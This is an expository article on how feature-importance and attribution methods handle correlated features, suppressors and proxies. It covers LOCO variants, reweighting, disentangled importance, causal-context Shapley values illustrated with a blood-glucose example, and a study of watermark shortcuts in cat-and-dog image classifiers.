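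Decorrelated LOCO also has practical problems. In one simulation, the target is 5·w plus noise, and another feature is 3·w² plus noise. The score then depends on predictions for cases such as w = 2 with the other feature at 0, although that feature is always near 12 when w = 2. The estimated importance of w was far too low. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend ordinary LOCO divided by the variance of the feature's residual. In a linear model, this also equals the squared coefficient, and it doesn't require predictions for impossible cases, but some distortion remains when the model is non-linear.

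### Reweighting the cases

Decorrelated LOCO corrects the score after training. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, apply a similar idea during training, using a technique from causal inference. To make feature j independent of the others, they give each case the weight

weight = p(x_j) / p(x_j | other features)

Cases count for more when their value of x_j is more surprising given the other features. An analyst estimates the two probabilities from the data, for instance by regressing x_j on the other features.

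In a simple example, two features x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 and agree in 80 percent of cases, and the average target is 5·x1 − 3·x2. The target averages 0.8·0 + 0.2·5 = 1 when x2 = 0 and 0.2·(−3) + 0.8·2 = 1 when x2 = 1, so its average is the same for both values of x2. The method assigns a weight of 0.625 to cases where the features agree and 2.5 to the others. The weighted average is 2.5 for x2 = 0 and −0.5 for x2 = 1.

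Fröhlich and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method detects a feature that would otherwise go unnoticed. They call a feature a signal if changing it alone can change the best prediction, and noise otherwise. But in this example x2 is uncorrelated with the target and only corrects x1, so the method has labelled a suppressor as a signal. The same happens in the two-feature example, where reweighting turns the flat relationship between x2 and the target into a slope of −0.59.

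A few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. Fröhlich and colleagues measure this by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w here is the weight of a case. In the example with zeros and ones, it is 64 percent of the actual number of cases. But with two normally distributed features, the variance of the weights is infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5, and the correlation in the two-feature example is 0.57. The method therefore caps the largest weights and spreads the excess over the other cases until the effective sample size reaches a chosen minimum, which was 25 percent in the experiments with random forests. A lower minimum removes more of the correlation but leaves the model a smaller effective sample to learn from.

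Each split in a random forest's trees divides the cases in two by the value of one feature. At every split, the modified forest calculates separate weights for each candidate feature and chooses the split that most reduces the weighted spread of the target, relative to the spread before the split. A feature's importance is the sum of the reductions from its splits, each scaled by the number of cases and the spread of the target at that split. For neural networks, Fröhlich and colleagues instead pick one feature at a time, favouring those with large gradients, and draw the next batch of training cases according to that feature's weights.

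The main simulation with forests has up to 100 features, six of them correlated. In the hardest linear case, the target is x1 + x2 plus noise. These two features have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with x3, which is not used to compute the target. The correlation with x1 + x2 is about 0.96 for x3 and 0.84 for x1 or x2 alone, so a tree that can split on only one feature at a time will tend to split on x3.

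Fröhlich and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well the importance scores separate signals from noise. With 5,000 cases, 100 features and little noise, the ordinary forest scored 0.417, exactly the value for a ranking that puts x3 first and the two real signals next. Reweighting raised the score to 0.656 for normally distributed features and to 0.999 for features with only three possible values. With 500 cases, reweighting helped less for the normal features and not at all for the three-valued ones. It hardly changed prediction on ordinary test data.

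The results are good evidence that reweighting keeps proxies from outranking the features they stand in for. The simulation does not test suppressors, since all seven of its target functions rise with their signal features, which are never negatively correlated. Including a suppressor would have required deciding whether to count it as a correct answer, and under the paper's definition it would have been one.

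### Sharing the signal

*Disentangled Feature Importance*, which Wasserman co-wrote, argues instead that a score of zero for a proxy is right for someone choosing which features to keep, but wrong for someone asking where the predictive signal shows up in the data. Its method turns the features into independent variables z and measures how much of the prediction's variance depends on each. It then passes each z's importance back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each feature changes with that z.

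The transformation comes from optimal transport, a theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. For standardised, normally distributed features it is the same as correlation-based whitening. In the two-feature example, treating the features as normal, reversing it gives

x1 = 0.955·z1 + 0.296·z2

x2 = 0.296·z1 + 0.955·z2

The correlations of z1 and z2 with the target are the CAR scores from before, 0.819 and −0.254, and their squares, 0.671 and 0.064, are the importances. The scores of the original features are then

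x1: 0.955²·0.671 + 0.296²·0.064 = 0.62

x2: 0.296²·0.671 + 0.955²·0.064 = 0.12

The suppressor, x2, gets a positive score because disentangled importance squares the parts of its signal from z1 and z2 before adding them. In x2's correlation with the target, the two parts cancel: 0.296·0.819 − 0.955·0.254 = 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. When squared, they contribute 0.059 each.

The scores of 0.62 and 0.12 are also the Shapley values of R² for this example. Disentangled importance and Shapley values always agree in a linear model with two features, as multiplying out the formulas shows, but they can differ when there are more. In the example with eleven sensors, disentangled importance gives the suppressor 0.24 and each informative sensor 0.08, while the Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.055. Both methods rank the suppressor first, though disentangled importance puts it closer to the informative sensors.

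In the proxy example, disentangled importance gives x1 a score of 0.30 and x2 0.20. By this measure, the proxy scores higher than the suppressor did, whereas decorrelated LOCO gives the proxy 0 and the suppressor 0.35.

The paper's first simulation is also a proxy case. The target is 5·x1 plus noise, and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The linear formula divides the explained variance of 25 into 17 for x1 and 8 for x2. In the simulation, the method similarly gave x1 a score of at least 16 and assigned some importance to x2. Decorrelated LOCO assigned importance only to x1. Ordinary LOCO gave x1 a much lower score. The version that divides by the residual variance should in theory have given 25, but its score was also much lower, probably because the estimates came from random forests.

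Sharing credit makes sense when several features measure the same thing. The paper applies its method to 611 samples of HIV, with 832 features in 14 groups, to learn what makes the virus resistant to an antibody. The three highest-scoring groups are the antibody's binding footprint, sites that vary together with that footprint, and sites where attached sugars may affect this antibody. These groups are correlated, and a researcher looking for sources of resistance would not want one of them rated unimportant because another was also in the data.

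The paper describes the score as the amount of predictive signal that a feature carries or reflects. That description fits a proxy, but it doesn't explain why the suppressor in the two-feature example scores 0.12, since the suppressor carries no signal.

### Dropping the correlated features

The simplest correction removes the competition. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, score each feature as follows:

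1. Find the features that are correlated with it among cases with the same target value.
2. Drop them from the data.
3. Train one random forest on the remaining features and another on the same features without the one being scored.
4. Report the difference in accuracy.

A second version first sorts the features into groups with a clustering algorithm and, for each feature, drops the rest of its group.

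In the two-feature example, the features' correlation at a fixed target value is that of their noises, 0.8, so each feature is scored without the other. With ideal classifiers, x1 raises accuracy from 50 to 84 percent and scores 34 points, while x2, the suppressor, scores 0. In the proxy example, x1 scores 34 points and x2 scores 29. This is the only correction here that gives the suppressor a score of 0, because it first discards the feature whose noise the suppressor cancels. Testing each feature alone would give the same results.

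The correction may be less reliable with many features. Zhou and colleagues skip a correlated feature if dropping it does not noticeably change the accuracy. In the example with eleven sensors, dropping any single informative sensor makes no noticeable difference. If the check considers one sensor at a time, all ten informative sensors stay in the data and the suppressor keeps its high score.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on real data. Their main example uses seven measurements of 210 wheat kernels from three varieties. One of them, compactness, is calculated from the area and perimeter, and an ordinary forest gives it almost no importance. The correction raises the score for compactness slightly and the scores for area and perimeter a lot. A measurement that is hardly correlated with the others keeps its score.

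In data on heart disease, the correction raised the scores of age and gender from almost zero to substantial values. Zhou and colleagues consider this correct because both are known to matter for the heart. They add that most of the variables should be important because researchers had selected them. This argument supports the correction where it raises a score that was too low, but it can't show when a score is too high, because nearly every increase counts as an improvement. A better test would include a known suppressor, whose score should fall.

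### Must a useless feature score zero?

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a minimal axiom for judging such methods:

importance of x_j = 0 if and only if x_j is independent of y given all the other features

They argue that researchers can disagree about how to rank useful features, but should agree that a feature with no information of its own deserves no credit. They also want importance scores to support statistical tests, and statisticians already have many tests of whether a feature is independent of the target given the others.

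The axiom requires that proxies receive zero importance. LOCO and decorrelated LOCO satisfy it under standard assumptions about the noise, and so does permutation importance if the model is optimal. An earlier counterexample, in which permutation importance is positive although no feature predicts the target, relies on two identical features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

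Shapley values can credit a feature that the target does not depend on. In a simulation where the target depends on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6, the other feature gets 18 percent of the total credit by the linear formula. Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticise disentangled importance for the same reason, and say it can lead to many false discoveries. Its defenders would reply that the second feature does contain some of the signal. Both points are correct, and the dispute is over whether a score should measure how much the target depends on a feature or how much of the signal the feature contains.

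The axiom conflicts with the data-centred view on suppressors. Once x1 is known, the suppressor x2 provides information about y, so the "if and only if" requires a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues' statistical association property allows a non-zero score only for features associated with the target, which x2 is not. No method can satisfy both in the two-feature example, however much data it has. Reyero Lobo and colleagues count it as a success that permutation importance can be positive for a feature that is unrelated to the target on its own.

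When the target is the product of the two coins, the axiom works better than the data-centred rule. Each coin is informative once the other is known, so the axiom requires a positive score for each. But it applies regardless of why a feature becomes informative in combination with others, so it requires a positive score for a suppressor too.

| Score | x1 | Suppressor x2 | x1 | Proxy x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
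| LOCO | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Slope after reweighting | 0.74 | −0.59 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Forest correction (points of accuracy) | 34 | 0 | 34 | 29 |

The word "decorrelated" therefore covers two standards of fairness. Decorrelated LOCO and reweighting measure how the prediction would change if a feature varied independently of the rest, so that a proxy isn't unfairly credited for its correlation with other features. Under the standard used by disentangled importance and the forest correction, it is unfair to deny a proxy credit for a signal because other features share it.

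Neither standard alone protects against suppressors, and a score of zero means something different under each. A feature with a decorrelated LOCO of zero adds nothing to the other features, though it may be closely related to the target. If a feature scores zero after the forest correction, it has shown no predictive value without the features it is correlated with, but the full model may still depend on it heavily.

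## Breakfast and a blood sugar test

Corrections for correlation use only the statistics of the data. Martin and Haufe argue that an analyst who wants to know why a feature helps prediction also needs to know what causes what. Their main example is a blood sugar test that goes slightly wrong.

A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes. The patient should have skipped breakfast but ate it anyway. The glucose reading G depends on the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, C, and on the diagnosis, Y:

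G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Y is 1 for patients with diabetes, who make up 15 percent, and 0 for everyone else. C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise U has a standard deviation of 10. What patients eat does not depend on whether they have diabetes. The causal graph is

diabetes → glucose ← carbohydrates

so glucose is a collider and carbohydrates are a suppressor.

### Three patients with the same glucose

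The probability of diabetes follows from Bayes' rule in three steps:

1. For a given breakfast, glucose follows a bell curve centred on 85 + 0.4·C in patients without diabetes and on 125 + 0.4·C in patients with it.
2. The log of the ratio of the two curves at G is 0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 105), which is zero halfway between the centres.
3. Adding the log odds before the test, log(15/85) = −1.73, gives log odds of 0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109.3).

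Suppose three patients all have a glucose of 130.

| Carbohydrates | Typical glucose without diabetes | Typical glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 0.99 |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 0.21 |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | 0.0004 |

A model that gives these probabilities is right about all three patients. Food doesn't explain a glucose of 130 in someone who ate almost nothing, so diabetes is the likely cause. After 100 grams of carbohydrate, 130 is close to normal.

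At a fixed glucose, each extra 10 grams of carbohydrate divides the odds of diabetes by about five. This does not mean that breakfast protects against diabetes. Of all patients who ate 100 grams, 15 percent have diabetes, the same as among those who ate 20. If the patient who ate 60 grams had eaten 100, their glucose would have been 146 instead of 130. The formula would still give a probability of 0.21, because the effects of the larger breakfast and the higher glucose cancel out.

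On a chart of Shapley values, large breakfasts misleadingly appear to lower the risk of diabetes. Martin and Haufe compute these values by comparing the best predictions of the target from different sets of features. For the best model, this is the same as SHAP with conditional expectations. Carbohydrates alone do not change the prediction. Glucose alone gives a probability of 0.18, and adding carbohydrates moves it to 0.99 for the first patient and almost to zero for the third. Averaging over both orders of adding the features gives carbohydrates a score of 0.41 at 20 grams and −0.09 at 100 grams.

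### The same data under another graph

Most readers reject that conclusion because they know something about breakfast and diabetes. The data alone do not rule it out. Consider a different graph, in which carbohydrates raise glucose, glucose raises the risk of diabetes, and carbohydrates also lower that risk directly:

carbohydrates → glucose → diabetes

carbohydrates → diabetes

Suppose the same formula for the log odds of diabetes, 0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109.3), now describes how the disease arises. Each extra gram of carbohydrate directly lowers the log odds by 0.16. It also raises glucose by 0.4, which raises the log odds by 0.16. These effects cancel, so breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in the population, just as in the original graph. If glucose also has the same distribution for each breakfast as before, the two graphs produce identical data. But in the second graph, carbohydrates do protect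 people whose glucose stays fixed.

Lin and Zhang (2018) describe the general problem that two causal networks with quite different structures can share one joint probability distribution. No algorithm can then tell them apart without experimental data. Researchers usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph's structure implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. If there are also no hidden common causes, only the original graph is compatible with the data. Faithfulness seems a safe assumption in the breakfast example, but it fails in König and colleagues' exam example, where attending a review session helps students yet has no association with their scores.

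An experiment can distinguish the two graphs only if it intervenes on the right variable. If researchers assigned breakfasts at random, 15 percent of patients would have diabetes under either graph, whatever they ate. If they instead held everyone's glucose at 130, the share would remain 15 percent under the original graph but rise to 38 percent under the other.

Arah (2008) makes a similar point about regression in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*. When adding a variable changes or reverses an association, as in suppression, statistical criteria cannot determine whether the analyst should adjust for it. The data still narrow the choice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry explains, observed correlations and experiments limit which causal models are possible.

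### Setting a value instead of observing it

Causal-context Shapley (cc-Shapley) values use the graph to avoid the misleading association. They rely on the difference between observing a value and setting it. A doctor who observes a glucose of 130 learns something about its causes, breakfast and diabetes. If an intervention sets glucose to 130, the value carries no information about either. In the graph, an intervention deletes all arrows into the variable it sets. Researchers write this one as do(G = 130), or do(G) for short.

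When a Shapley value compares predictions with and without a feature, the features already known form the context. Martin and Haufe set the context and only observe the feature they are scoring. For a feature X and a context S, they define its importance as

importance of X in context S = E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the average of the target under the stated conditions. The cc-Shapley value averages this importance over all possible contexts, with the same weights as an ordinary Shapley value.

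For carbohydrates there are two contexts:

1. With no context, the importance is E[Y | C] − E[Y]. Diabetes does not depend on breakfast, so this is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.
2. With glucose as context, the intervention deletes both arrows in the graph. Neither the breakfast nor the glucose value then reveals anything about diabetes, so the importance is again 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

The average is zero for every patient. For glucose, the context is carbohydrates. Nothing in the graph causes carbohydrates, so setting them is the same as observing them, and glucose keeps its ordinary Shapley value.

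The result generalises because an intervention only deletes arrows. It cannot connect a feature to the target if the graph separates them, so such a feature always scores zero. If the graph is faithful, every feature without an association with the target scores zero, as the data-centred definition requires. If the graph is not faithful, the method can do better than that definition. In the exam example, suppose that doing the homework makes students less likely to attend the session. Attendance is worth zero points alone and two points once homework is set. The cc-Shapley value averages these, so among students who did the same homework, the score for attendance is one point higher for those who attended than for those who did not. cc-Shapley values therefore distinguish attendance from a suppressor, which M-plots do not.

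The scores no longer add up to the prediction, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. For the patient who ate 20 grams, the probability of diabetes is 0.84 above average. Of this, 0.44 is assigned to glucose, nothing to carbohydrates, and the remaining 0.41 to no feature (the parts are rounded). The score for glucose does not change, although Martin and Haufe write that the suppressor's information now counts towards its importance. The ordinary Shapley value for glucose already included that information.

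The zero for carbohydrates also depends entirely on the graph. With the alternative graph, the same data give carbohydrates a cc-Shapley value of 0.31 at 20 grams and −0.19 at 100. (One of Martin and Haufe's lemmas implies that these should equal the ordinary values of 0.41 and −0.09. The lemma overlooks cases where the scored feature is itself a common cause of the context and the target, as carbohydrates are here.)

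### Earlier causal versions

Several earlier methods also combine Shapley values with interventions, but they intervene on different things. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues for marginal expectations by considering only the numbers entered into an algorithm, which has the advantage of requiring no causal graph of the world. Marginal SHAP gives carbohydrates a negative score at 100 grams, which is correct for the algorithm because entering a large breakfast while holding glucose fixed lowers the output.

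In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) object that people explain events by how the world works. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, and it is 13 degrees on both an autumn day and a winter day. Marginal expectations give the two predictions the same explanation, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and may be cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues therefore intervene on the real features and record how the model's output changes, including through indirect effects such as the season's effect on temperature. They construct four causal graphs with the same distribution of features. Their causal Shapley values differ between the graphs, while marginal and conditional Shapley values do not.

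In the breakfast example, however, causal Shapley values again assign importance to carbohydrates, the suppressor. The model's output depends on both inputs, so carbohydrates affect it even when glucose is fixed. Martin and Haufe call the resulting negative score false. It is false as a claim about diabetes but not as a claim about the model, which is what Heskes and colleagues set out to explain.

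The do-Shapley method intervenes on all features and measures the effect on the real target. As *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes, a feature that is not a direct or indirect cause of the target gets zero. In the breakfast example, both features get zero, because changing a glucose reading does not cure diabetes. Someone looking for a treatment needs that answer, but it doesn't help a doctor make a diagnosis.

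Asymmetric Shapley values add features only in causal order. When Martin and Haufe adapt them to the target, carbohydrates get zero and glucose gets the whole difference from the average. They prefer their own method because the asymmetric one treats chains inconsistently. It credits a feature that affects the target through another feature, but not one that the target affects through another feature, such as the asterisk that a laboratory prints next to high readings.

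For the patient with a glucose of 130 and 100 grams of carbohydrate, the methods give these scores, in units of probability:

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley, observed context | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| SHAP with marginal expectations | −0.23 | 0.08 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.19 | 0.04 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, adapted to the target | 0 | −0.15 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.06 |

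Even the sign of the score for glucose depends on the version of Shapley values used. The marginal and causal versions give a positive score because a glucose of 130 raises the model's output after a typical breakfast. The versions that compare predictions of the target give more weight to the fact that 130 is low for someone who ate so much. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any paper with Shapley values name the version it computes.

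### Simulations and proteins

Martin and Haufe tested their method on random linear systems, a second diabetes example and protein data.

They generated 3,000 linear systems, each with eight features and a target. In each system they fitted the weight of one feature, X1, in three ways: alone, with a second feature X2 observed, and with X2 set by an intervention. If X2 was mainly a collider between X1 and the target, observing X2 usually moved the weight of X1 far from its value when X1 was fitted alone. Setting X2 left the weight unchanged.

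The researchers used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to infer the graphs from the data instead of giving them to the method. This is possible if all relationships are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes. The simulated systems were designed to meet these conditions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work without a known graph when the conditions hold, but few analysts can be sure that their own data meet them.

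The second diabetes example is non-linear and involves patients who skipped breakfast. The features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A higher BMI raises the probability of diabetes, from 12 percent at a BMI of 25 to 27 percent at 35. Both BMI and diabetes also directly raise the two blood measurements. But ordinary Shapley values make a high BMI look protective. Among patients with the same blood measurements, those with a high BMI are less likely to have diabetes, because their BMI accounts for part of the high values. Contexts that include at least one blood measurement make up two thirds of the score.

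The cc-Shapley value of BMI is positive. Neither blood measurement affects BMI or diabetes, so setting them leaves BMI with the same importance in all four contexts as it has alone. BMI is both a cause of the disease and a suppressor here, so a method that deleted suppressors would lose a real risk factor.

The real data come from a 2005 study of signalling proteins in single cells, for which researchers have a causal graph. Martin and Haufe kept eight proteins, sorted each concentration into three levels, and predicted the level of the protein PKA from the other seven. For the protein Jnk, ordinary and cc-Shapley values looked similar. High levels of PKC went with slightly higher PKA when PKC was considered alone, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. The cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relationship. Many cases with high levels of a third protein, P38, also had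 negative ordinary Shapley values, in contrast to P38's relationship with PKA when considered alone.

This is weaker evidence than the simulations. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so Martin and Haufe compared each method with the importance of each protein alone, a standard they consider insufficient. They also computed both kinds of score on cases simulated from a causal model fitted to the measurements. The test would not detect an error in the graph or the fitted model.

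### Features that matter only together

Scoring each feature alone, as activation patterns and the data-centred answer keys in effect do, would have been a much simpler way for Martin and Haufe to remove suppressors, but it would also give zero to the two coins whose product is the target. If the coins c1 and c2 are each scored +1 or −1, the target is y = c1·c2. Each coin has an importance of 0 alone and y once the other is set. Its cc-Shapley value is therefore y/2, and together the coins account for the whole target.

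An answer key that admitted every feature that is informative in combination would also admit all suppressors, and data cannot always separate the two cases. Suppose y is a secret bit (+1 or −1), c1 is a random key, and c2 is the encrypted bit, c1·y. Multiplying c2 by c1 recovers y, so y = c1·c2 again, and the data are identical to those from the coins. This time the graph is

key → encrypted bit ← secret

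and the key is a suppressor. It removes the random sign changes from the encrypted bit and contains nothing of the secret. With this graph, the cc-Shapley value of the key is zero, while the encrypted bit still gets y/2.

Faithfulness can't be used to distinguish the coins from the cipher, because in both cases any two of the three variables are independent, even though the arrows in each graph should make some of them associated. A benchmark builder who wants to include joint effects and exclude suppressors therefore has to specify how the data were generated. This is easy with artificial data, where the builder writes the rules, but hard with hospital data.

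### The price of a causal answer

To use cc-Shapley values, an analyst needs the causal graph and the mechanism by which each variable depends on its causes. Given the graph, the analyst can often estimate the mechanisms by training a model to predict each variable from its direct causes. The analyst then simulates cases with the context set to fixed values and fits two models to them, one with the scored feature and one without.

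The number of contexts doubles with every additional feature. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 contexts, which means fitting about a million models. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations for related methods but did not study them.

A harder requirement is that there are no hidden common causes. In the two-feature example, the noises have a correlation of 0.8, which could arise in two ways. If x2 disturbs x1, the graph has the same form as the breakfast example. If some third quantity disturbs both, we learn nothing about the noise in x1 by setting x2. The suppressor x2 scores zero under both graphs. But for the case x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the score of x1 is −0.08 under the first graph and 0.76 under the second, although the data are identical. Martin and Haufe exclude the second graph by assumption unless the third quantity is among the variables, but that graph describes many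 typical suppressors, such as a heartbeat that reaches two electrodes.

Haufe and colleagues report that advice on what to change has a similar limit. Exact recommendations generally require knowing the full causal model, which observational data do not provide, although some methods can work with partial knowledge.

Finally, each feature must have the same meaning in every case. PatternLocal has the same requirement, and the pixels of ordinary photographs do not meet it. An analyst would first have to find variables such as "ear" or "sofa" in the images, a problem called causal representation learning. Martin and Haufe leave images out for this reason.

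## Watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs

Attribution maps of photographs sometimes highlight things unrelated to the subject, such as a watermark. Suppression is one possible reason, since a network that detects a watermark can subtract it from the animal underneath. The network may also be using the watermark to guess the answer, or the attribution method may highlight anything bright or sharp-edged. *Feature salience*, which Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe released in February 2026, tests these explanations against one another.

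### The horse and the copyright tag

The study revisits a well-known case from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). That paper examined two classifiers of everyday photographs, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older type that applies a linear model to statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses about equally well. The researchers mapped the classifiers' decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

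When the researchers then removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction or its map.

Other researchers drew broader conclusions. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that explaining a single test image can be enough to expose such a shortcut. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another network on the same kind of photographs, found the watermark highlighted, and took this as confirmation that the network relied on it. That inference is valid only if the map would not highlight the watermark for a network that does not rely on it.

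### Training with and without a shortcut

Clark and his co-authors took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80 percent of the dog photographs but only 20 percent of the cat photographs have a watermark, a translucent white logo with text that covers part of the image, so the watermark helps predict the class. In the second, half of each class has the watermark, so it carries no information about the animal but may act as a suppressor. The third has no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

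The table gives the networks' AUROC on test photographs from each version.

| Watermark in training | Test: tied to class | Test: balanced | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row is good evidence that the networks learned the shortcut, because they do best when the watermark still indicates a dog and lose accuracy when it doesn't. The loss is larger on balanced photographs than on photographs without watermarks. On balanced photographs, the watermark pushes random cats and dogs towards "dog", which disrupts their ranking. If no photograph has a watermark, the networks lose the same clue for every photograph, so the ranking suffers less.

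### Four predictions

The researchers then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods to all the networks. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the two averages are equal. The watermark covers 12 percent of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that the area receives about a quarter of the total importance.

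Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| What drives the scores | Expected relative importance of the watermarked area |
|---|---|
| Information about the class | clearly highest if the watermark was tied to the class in training |
| Suppression | much higher after balanced training than after training without watermarks |
| Novelty | high only if the network never saw the watermark in training |
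| Visual salience | high whenever the watermark is visible, whatever the training |

If the first explanation is right and the watermark always has the same position, that area should also score highly in photographs without the watermark, because its absence is as informative as its presence.

The next table averages the published results for cats and dogs. The last column covers photographs without a watermark, for all three kinds of training.

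| Method | Tied to class | Balanced | Absent in training | No watermark in photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.0–1.2 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.1–1.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Brightness of the photograph | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

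Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP values using gradients, and the two versions of LRP differ in how they pass importance back through the layers. The methods in the last two rows do not use a network.

The pattern fits salience best. Whether the watermark is visible explains 45 to 67 percent of the variation in relative importance across the three kinds of training. Whether it was tied to the class or balanced in training explains 2 to 3 percent. Including the networks trained without the watermark raises the share explained by training to 8 to 31 percent, mainly because those networks gave the watermark the highest scores. For that reason, the researchers do not completely rule out novelty or class information as explanations.

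The 2 to 3 percent figure understates the effect of training because half of the test photographs have no watermark. The published means and standard errors imply roughly 10 to 20 percent for watermarked photographs alone, which is still too little for a practical test. With integrated gradients, a randomly chosen map from a network that uses the shortcut scores higher than one from a balanced network only about 70 percent of the time, and someone checking a single network has no second map for comparison.

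### Brightness and the choice of zero

The scores in the table alone do not rule out suppression. A map might highlight the watermark because a balanced network subtracts it, or because the watermark disturbs the output of a network trained without watermarks. Watermarking half the photographs does lower the AUROC of networks trained without watermarks from 0.90 to 0.87. On the model-centred view, the maps for these networks should therefore give the watermark some importance, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that the maps are largely independent of the model.

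A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the image itself affects the importance scores. The researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The photographs looked the same and the shortcut was just as useful, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.86 for the networks that learned it. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the white watermark now lowered the importance of the watermarked area. Integrated gradients gave the same result for networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ mostly still gave the watermark more importance.

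The reversal is easy to explain for integrated gradients, because its scores grow with a feature's distance from the baseline, here zero. With the usual encoding, a white pixel is farthest from zero, and a black pixel always scores zero. Reversing the encoding has the same effect as replacing a black baseline with a white one.

"Salience" therefore covers two different things. A white logo is equally conspicuous to a person under either encoding, so visual salience cannot explain why its score falls. Three of the five methods respond strongly to the size of the numbers that encode the image. The other two seem to respond more to edges and other sharp structures, as the Laplace filter does. The absolute value of that filter's output is the same under either encoding.

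The researchers also manipulated the lightness of whole photographs, using 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a third, they kept lightness within a normal range and unrelated to the class. Networks trained on the first version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar photographs but only 0.64 on the balanced ones.

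Each image had separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, and the researchers measured how much importance each method assigned to lightness. Under every training condition, four of the five methods assigned it more importance in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, even though a dark photograph is as informative about the class as a bright one. The fifth method, deconvolution, produced scores that did not vary with lightness after balanced or normal training. After training with the shortcut, its scores rose for both dark and bright photographs, as they should if they reflect information about the class.

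### Would decorrelation help?

Removing correlations between pixels would not remove the dependence on brightness. Partial regression can give a suppressor's residual zero weight in a linear model, but a deep network trained on a few thousand photographs will rarely be completely unresponsive to a group of pixels. Integrated gradients still multiplies any remaining response by the distance from the baseline.

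Whitening could even make the watermark more prominent, because it emphasises sharp shapes over smooth areas. That helped in the tetromino images, but here the sharp shape is a logo that may be irrelevant. Nobody in the study whitened these photographs, so this is a prediction.

### What absolute values hide

The researchers removed the signs of all scores before measuring importance. Suppose a watermark adds 1 to a pixel on the animal, x1, and 1 to a pixel beside it, x2. In a network that computes x1 − x2, these changes contribute 1 and −1, so the watermark cancels out. In a network that computes x1 + x2, they contribute 1 and 1, so the network counts the watermark as evidence for "dog". Without signs, the watermark changes both networks' importance maps in the same way, although only the second network uses it as a shortcut.

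In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made a related objection to an earlier claim that maps hardly change when a network's weights are replaced by random ones. Using integrated gradients on images of handwritten digits, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network when the values kept their signs. The correlation of the absolute values was about 0.4, even with black pixels left out, because the method multiplies both sets of gradients by the same pixel values.

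Keeping the signs of the scores would make the maps more informative about the shortcut. Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline. Subtracting the plain photograph's total from the watermarked photograph's total therefore gives the amount by which the watermark changes the output. But anyone who has both photographs can measure that change directly, without a map.

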